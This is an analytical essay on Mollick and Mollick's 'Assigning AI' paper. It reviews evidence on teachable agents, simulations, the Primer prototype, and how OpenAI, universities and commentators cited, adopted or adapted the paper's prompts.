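*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explores a more radical method, making a model unlearn material so it can play a convincing beginner. It also notes that teaching is a weaker exercise without guidance, because students may give the answer instead of prompting the pupil to reason.

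### Evidence from teachable agents

In most experiments with AI pupils, known as teachable agents, the human explains and the AI learns, whereas in the Mollicks' prompt the AI explains first and the human corrects it. These experiments therefore test learning by teaching in general rather than the Mollicks' exercise.

In ALTER-Math, a large project of this kind, middle school students guide an AI peer through math problems and correct its mistakes. It runs on "weak" language models by design, according to the University of Utah, and more than 50,000 students have used it since October 2023.

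The published results are encouraging but incomplete. In Fischer's (2025) interview, *5 Questions With The Developers Of ALTER-Math*, project leader Wanli Xing described a study of more than 1,600 students without full random assignment. Xing said learning gains were 1.56 times higher, but compared them once with "typical improvement rates" and once with a control group, so the figure's exact meaning is unclear.

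Renaissance Philanthropy's *Closing the Equation* describes a randomized trial of ALTER-Math with 619 girls and 562 boys. Girls and boys who used it made similar gains, while the control group had a significant gender gap. Renaissance Philanthropy runs the program that supports the project. The report doesn't include an overall effect on learning, so readers can't tell whether the gap closed because girls learned more or because boys learned less.

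Larger trials should help. *RE-ALTER* (Li and Xing, 2025) registers a three-month randomized trial with at least 32 teachers and 1,600 students. J-PAL's *A Large RCT of ALTER-Math* describes a planned trial with 50 schools and 7,500 students, who would use the software weekly over a 28-week term and take Florida's state mathematics test.

*Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (Uchida, Ishimaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment on how long learning lasts. Ten university students studied English words and idioms with and without an AI pupil. With the AI, they corrected a faulty sentence and spent three minutes explaining the correction to GPT-4o, which played a beginner and asked questions. Students scored similarly under both conditions immediately afterwards, but three and seven days later they scored higher on the material they had taught the AI.

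One participant did far worse with the AI and found it stressful, and several complained that it kept asking the same questions. With ten people and ten questions per test, a few lucky or unlucky answers could change the results.

### Which role do students prefer?

In *Investigating Students' Preferences for AI Roles in Mathematical Modelling*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared five roles. Their 26 participants were university students outside science and engineering who had taken no university mathematics. Each first solved a problem alone, then worked on five more with the AI as tutor, teaching assistant, peer, excellent student and struggling student. The order of the roles varied between groups, and participants had four minutes for each problem.

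On a scale from 1 (most preferred) to 5, the tutor received an average rank of 2.35 and the struggling student 4.42. Participants also found the struggling student least helpful and hardest to work with. The other four roles did not differ significantly from one another.

The study shows very little about which role a teacher should choose. With only 26 participants, it could easily have missed real differences between the four preferred roles. It compared the roles on preferences and impressions, not on how much people learned. The struggling student's low rank is unsurprising, because the researchers designed it to be confused and make frequent errors while participants had four minutes to solve a problem. People may dislike such a partner and still learn from correcting it when they have time and know they are meant to correct it.

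### A scene with a decision in it

The simulator is for students who know a concept and need practice using it in a new situation. Its prompt, written in the student's voice, requests a scenario with problems to solve and has blanks for the concept, the situation and the roles. After four exchanges, the model has to set up "a consequential choice", then end the scene and give the student feedback on how they did and what to do better next time.

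In Mollick and Mollick's example, the concept is psychological safety, the shared sense that team members can speak up without being punished or humiliated. The scenario is a team meeting with diverse opinions and conflicting goals. A student might lead the meeting while the AI plays everyone else. One character could call the deadline unrealistic and another could mock the remark, forcing the student to respond on the spot. After the fourth exchange, the student might have to choose whether to reopen a plan the boss has already approved. The feedback should address how the student handled dissent rather than whether the project succeeded.

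A simulation's story can keep students from practicing the concept. The model may get stuck in a loop and never give them a real chance to apply it. Even a lively, coherent scene can distract them with its plot. Students who don't know the setting have to make sense of it while applying the concept, which puts an extra load on working memory. In a scene about a hospital merger, for example, they could end up working to understand hospital mergers instead of the concept.

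The Mollicks suggest that teachers review the concept beforehand and tell students to keep the purpose of the role-play in mind. Afterwards, students consider whether the choice tested the concept. They also have to judge the feedback, because the model has no information about their level and may be wrong about the concept.

### From one prompt to Primer

The Mollicks' team had been building teaching simulations for ten years, often spending months or years on each. *AI Agents and Education* (Mollick, Mollick and colleagues, 2024) presents PitchQuest, a prototype that uses AI to reduce this work. Students pitch a business idea to an AI investor. Separate agents, each a copy of GPT-4 with its own instructions, prepared the student, played the investor, evaluated the pitch and reported to the instructor. To keep the conversation on track, the investor agent wrote hidden notes on the quality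 of the pitch, what was missing and what to do next.

The team found that AI handled pitching and negotiating well but had trouble with difficult conversations, conflict and ethical dilemmas. This weakens the case for the 2023 example, a meeting full of conflicting goals.

In *Primer*, Mollick, Mollick and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source system that lets teachers build simulations themselves. An AI agent interviews the teacher about the lesson, the students' level and their usual misconceptions. A second agent turns the answers into a design with learning goals, a scenario and criteria for feedback. The teacher can revise this design and must approve it before other agents write the characters and assemble the simulation.

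Students then meet three agents. The mentor checks what they already know and prepares them for the scene. The practice agent plays the other character and adjusts the difficulty. The feedback agent discusses specific moments from the record of the conversation.

Teachers can choose between two kinds of practice. In roleplay, students pursue a goal such as persuading someone or negotiating with them. In teachback, they explain a concept to a character who needs help with it, as they would with other teachable agents. Teachback combines the AI's student and simulator roles.

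Primer addresses several weaknesses of the 2023 prompt. Its agents work from the approved design and saved records, so they depend less on a model's memory of a long conversation. Primer also restores some of the human review that was lost when students began talking to the model directly, although the teacher still doesn't see each reply before the student does.

Between February and June 2026, the team tested Primer in individual two-hour video sessions with schoolteachers, who built a simulation and then played it as a student would. One teacher said the "questions it asked were questions I would ask." But these sessions and the team's own testing exposed many failures. The system misheard speech, struggled with background noise and failed to pass information between agents. Some designs were too detailed, some simulations drifted from the learning goal, and some agents helped too quickly.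 The system also treated teachers' pauses as the end of their turn and started talking, so the team made it wait longer before replying.

Mollick and colleagues describe Primer as a research prototype and state that the sessions "do not establish its effectiveness as a learning intervention". They advise against using it in classrooms without guardrails and further testing. They also warn that, because every conversation differs, the feedback may unfairly judge students on skills that their scene never gave them a chance to show.

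Drift and premature help are old problems. If they persist in a system with several agents and an approved design, they will probably also occur when a teacher relies on a single pasted prompt.

### The tool and the missing instructions

The role of tool gets one paragraph, although Mollick and Mollick call it "in many ways the most exciting use of AI". They mention writing software and poetry and having the AI act as an interview subject. Because such uses vary so much between classes, the Mollicks offer no prompt and encourage teachers to experiment and share what they find. In their summary table, they list a serious risk that students will outsource their thinking as well as their work.

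The paper doesn't explain how to tell work that AI can do for students from work they need to do themselves, and the difference depends on the lesson. A chatbot that writes the code for a chart may save time in a history class, but in a programming class it does the exercise for the student. The other roles are at least meant to keep students thinking by involving them in questions, corrections or decisions, while a tool that works perfectly can leave them with nothing to do.

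Recent data on how students use AI suggest that this gap matters. Many students in the Khanmigo trial avoided the reasoning the software was designed to prompt. Oreopoulos and colleagues likewise argue that AI tutoring works only if students use it to reason through mistakes, not to avoid effort. In their experiment with more than 6,000 middle schoolers, some students had to get three answers in a row right to master a skill. This rule alone did not improve later learning, but combining it with AI help produced the most encouraging results. The researchers conclude that the value of AI depends on such structure.

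But these students were using tutoring software, which is meant to limit shortcuts. The trials don't show how often students have an ordinary chatbot do their homework, which is the tool role's greatest risk.

The workshops at Procter & Gamble came closer to free use of AI as a tool, though the participants were adults. AI wrote more than three quarters of the sentences in many of the final proposals. People may still have thought the work through by guiding and checking the text, and some kept none of the AI's sentences. Only 38 percent of participants with AI used the prompts that the researchers suggested, and they did no better than the rest.

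A ready-made prompt for the tool might therefore have added little to the quality of students' work. Teachers need such a prompt less than they need a rule about which parts of the work students must do themselves. They could set a rule for each assignment and then test students on those parts without AI.

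## Who cited, adopted and adapted the paper

### Downloads and citations

In mid-June 2026, the SSRN page for Mollick and Mollick's paper showed 58,909 downloads and 159,249 abstract views. The download figure excludes people who got the paper from arXiv or a university's copy, and it includes people who saved the file but never opened it.

Scholars have probably cited "Assigning AI" dozens of times at the least, and possibly several hundred times, but the exact number is unclear. The profile *Lilach Mollick* on Rankless, which draws on the open index OpenAlex, listed 662 citations in June 2026, but that is the total for five of her papers. It also listed a stricter count of 293, which includes only citations from papers that others have cited in turn. The website Awesome LLM Papers listed 87 citations for "Assigning AI" alone in November 2025, without naming the index it used. Counts probably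 differ partly because the arXiv and SSRN versions have separate identifiers, so an index that doesn't merge them will split the paper's citations.

### A recipe for tutor prompts

A citation count also doesn't show why authors cited the paper. de Souza, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?*, cite it for two different purposes. In their introduction, they use it to help support the statement that teachers and students increasingly use LLMs, although the Mollicks collected no data on this. In their methods, they built prompts for an AI tutor from the elements the Mollicks recommend, including a role and goal, step-by-step instructions and constraints.

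Their tutor helps beginners with C programming exercises. They wrote one prompt for teaching through examples, one for explanations and analogies, and one for the Socratic method, in which the tutor leads the student with questions. In the examples prompt, they kept the Mollicks' "upbeat, encouraging" manner and the ban on immediate answers. They dropped the opening questions about the student's level and knowledge, and instructed the model not to assume that students can judge their own understanding. This improves on the 2023 tutor, which relies on what students report about themselves.

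Six judges who knew programming well then pretended to be beginners. They said "I don't know", gave wrong answers on purpose or asked for another explanation. Each judge worked through 25 exercises with every prompt on the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, for a total of 1,350 conversations and about 270 hours.

With the examples prompt, the three chatbots earned nearly the same average score, between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 5. All three were instructed not to give away the complete solution, but Gemini did so in 2 percent of conversations, ChatGPT in 21 percent and DeepSeek in 71 percent. This is the most important difference for a student who is supposed to write the program, but the average doesn't reflect it because it covers qualities such as correctness and relevance.

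DeepSeek also tended to answer the prompt with a long sample dialogue. The Mollicks tell the model to wait for the student in almost every prompt, but the examples prompt has no such line, so part of the trouble may come from the adaptation. The study rates how chatbots behave with pretend students and does not measure learning.

Other researchers assign roles to AI too, but using the same name for a role is weak evidence that they took the idea from the Mollicks, or even that they mean the same thing by it. For example, the tutor in Zhu and colleagues' experiment on role preferences explains the concepts in detail and gives the final answer once the student has understood, whereas the Mollicks' tutor is supposed to get the student to produce the answer.

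### OpenAI's two borrowed prompts

The best-documented adoption was by OpenAI. Its *Teaching with AI*, published on 31 August 2023, gave teachers four prompts credited to the Mollicks. The tutor and AI-student prompts match the June paper word for word, apart from the layout. The other two, which help teachers plan lessons and write explanations, examples and analogies, do not appear in the paper.

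OpenAI cut the advice around the prompts to two reminders. The first is that the model may be wrong, so the teacher is "the expert" and in charge of the material. The second is that the teacher knows the class best and can decide what to do after reviewing the output. These reminders suit a lesson plan, which a teacher can read before using it, but not the tutor or the AI student, because the student reads that output first.

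OpenAI shared the two prompts but left out most of the safeguards for that situation, including the teacher's trial runs and the student's transcript and reflection.

OpenAI linked to a set of answers on the model's limitations and bias, and described a teacher in Chennai who has students confirm ChatGPT's answers in other sources. It also stated that the Mollicks had developed the prompts for GPT-4. This was easy to miss, but it was important because the Mollicks' own chart showed that the tutor prompt did not work on GPT-3.5.

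OpenAI's help page *How can educators get started with ChatGPT?* includes the same four prompts and describes them as a collaboration with the Mollicks. The tutor prompt appears there under the heading "AI Independent Learning", but in the paper it was an assignment that a teacher tests, demonstrates and discusses with the class.

### Harvard's series, the universities and an open license

The Mollicks adapted the paper themselves in a series for Harvard Business Publishing that began in September 2023. The introduction set out the ground rules they gave their own students, because they thought students should know about errors and privacy before they start. Four articles, each with a prompt, covered AI as feedback generator, personal tutor, team coach and learner. No article covered the simulator or tool roles, and none covered the teammate role under that name. Bowdoin College's teaching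 center reposted the introduction ten days after it appeared.

Other universities pointed their staff to the paper itself. The University of Virginia's teaching site recommends it for showing a range of "thoughtful, intentional" uses and says the sample prompts and output make the ideas easy to apply. Brigham Young University hosts the complete June 2023 version, which includes all the prompts and warnings. At Harvard Medical School, the HMS Curriculum Fellows Program's *Journal Club* (2023) scheduled an hour on the paper for 27 September.

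Stanford's business school is a weaker case of independent adoption. Its resource list, *Exploring AI in the GSB Classroom* (2023), accompanied a session where Ethan Mollick gave the keynote. Six of the seven links lead to his blog, the Mollicks' March 2023 paper or Wharton's videos. The list links to a blog post on the seven roles but not to the full paper.

Anyone can now adapt the prompts in the library of Wharton Generative AI Labs, even commercially, as long as they credit the Mollicks. The license expressly excludes everything else on the site, which makes it easy to do as OpenAI did and take the prompts without the guidance. The library describes its "Devil's Advocate" prompt as a way to generate ideas for solving problems, whereas the 2023 prompt of the same name questions a team's decision.

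### Recommendation is not classroom use

None of these documents gives the number of classes that assigned one of the exercises, and there appears to be no such count anywhere. A download may or may not lead to an assignment. The classroom stories in OpenAI's guide don't help much either. Helen Crompton of Old Dominion University has graduate students use ChatGPT as a debate partner, a recruiter or a new boss, which is very close to the simulator, but OpenAI doesn't attribute the practice to the paper.

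Anthropic, OpenAI and Google introduced tutoring modes in 2025: Learning mode in Claude, study mode in ChatGPT and Guided Learning in Gemini. Like the Mollicks' tutor prompt, all three are meant to lead students through a problem with questions instead of simply giving the answer. OpenAI had published that prompt two years earlier, so some influence on study mode is plausible. But tutors taught by questioning long before 2023, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that any of the companies borrowed from the Mollicks.

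These modes replace the pasted prompt with a setting, so teachers don't have to copy a prompt or test its wording. But they also can't use the prompt to list mistakes students often make in their topic, and would have to supply those separately. A student who wants the answer can still go back to an ordinary chat.

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced limits on student use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. A ban on student use rules out the central idea of "Assigning AI", that students talk with the model themselves. It is more compatible with the Mollicks' March 2023 proposal, in which only the teacher uses the AI.

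### Which role for which learner?

Educators who have reviewed the paper mostly like the list of roles. Educators Technology's *7 approaches to using ai for learning* (2025) judged that the framework "has aged well", because its value lies in the roles and their risks rather than in the chatbots of 2023. That seems right, since teachers can still use the distinction between a tutor and a simulator, even though the compatibility chart was out of date within a year.

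In February 2026 Educators Technology praised the paper again, for moving the debate from whether to allow AI to how to design learning with it. This time it also criticized the framework for not fully addressing which learners each approach suits, and when. A high school student and a doctoral candidate might both use an AI tutor, but they need different amounts of freedom, support and checking.

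The paper covers this more than the criticism suggests. Mollick and Mollick reserve the mentor for students who have foundational knowledge, access to source texts and examples of good work. Students need instruction and practice in the topic before they use the AI student, and the simulator is for people who already "have something to think with". The mentor and tutor prompts also tell the AI to ask for the student's level.

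These conditions sort students by what they know about the topic, which is often more useful than sorting by age. A doctoral candidate who is new to a concept is no better prepared to catch a chatbot's errors about it than a high school student, and may be less prepared than a high school student who has studied it for a month.

Still, the criticism holds for the tutor, which has no such condition, and for the tool, which has no instructions at all. The rules are also nearly the same for students of every level. "Check class texts or other trusted sources" is reasonable to ask of a college student, but a twelve-year-old may need the teacher to choose the source and show how to compare it with the chatbot's answer.

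The February article also changes the framework in summarizing it. Its examples for the tool role are outlining, summarizing, transforming content and writing first drafts. None of these is among the Mollicks' examples. They mention summaries and outlines only in their introduction, as skills that students may fail to learn if AI does the work. The article warns against outsourcing thought and asks for clear boundaries, but a teacher who relied on its examples could assign the shortcuts that worried the Mollicks. The article also leaves out the prompts and the privacy rules that came with them.

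### From prompts for students to instructors who build

*Instructors as Innovators*, the Mollicks' follow-up of April 2024, gave instructors much of the responsibility for fitting an exercise to their class. The 2023 paper already had directions for writing one's own prompt, but the follow-up made building tools the main idea. The Mollicks argued that instructors have the skills needed to "program" an LLM because they know how to give directions, break a task into steps and gauge whether a student has understood. Teachers could make their own tools without much coding experience, instead of accepting a finished product chosen by someone else.

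The exercises are more elaborate than those of 2023. In a negotiation simulator, an AI mentor asks how much experience the student has, adjusts the complexity of the scenario to match, and then offers a choice of scenes. In "goal play", students remain themselves and use what they have learned to guide a fictional character, such as one who needs help setting goals. In other exercises, students critique a scene about groupthink, connect two concepts from the course, or write a case with the AI for a classmate to review.

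The paper also contains "blueprints", prompts that help an instructor write other prompts. One creates a tutor and another a teaching assistant. The Mollicks' team later developed this idea much further in Primer.

The model can repeat common misconceptions. The Mollicks warn that if it is asked about good ways to learn, it may recommend teaching to "learning styles", a popular myth in education. An instructor who knows the subject can spot the misconception while testing and put the correct account into the prompt.

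But the approach takes time, and the 2023 argument started from teachers' lack of it. The Mollicks call for extensive testing and customization of any chatbot or prompt before students get it. They want participation to be voluntary, which is fair to busy instructors but means that students will get these exercises only where someone has the time and interest to build them.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) supports the general idea. It describes 33 types of AI use that instructors designed for their own courses. Eight classes had interactive simulations, and eight had role-play in which students drew information out of AI-simulated people or organizations. The most common design, used in 25 classes, was a tool that helped students find course material and keep track of logistics.

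The trial tested instructors' own designs, not the Mollicks' prompts. The average class combined three teaching functions, so the improvement is hard to attribute to any one role. The instructors also had technical support from the research team, which most teachers working from a blueprint would not have.
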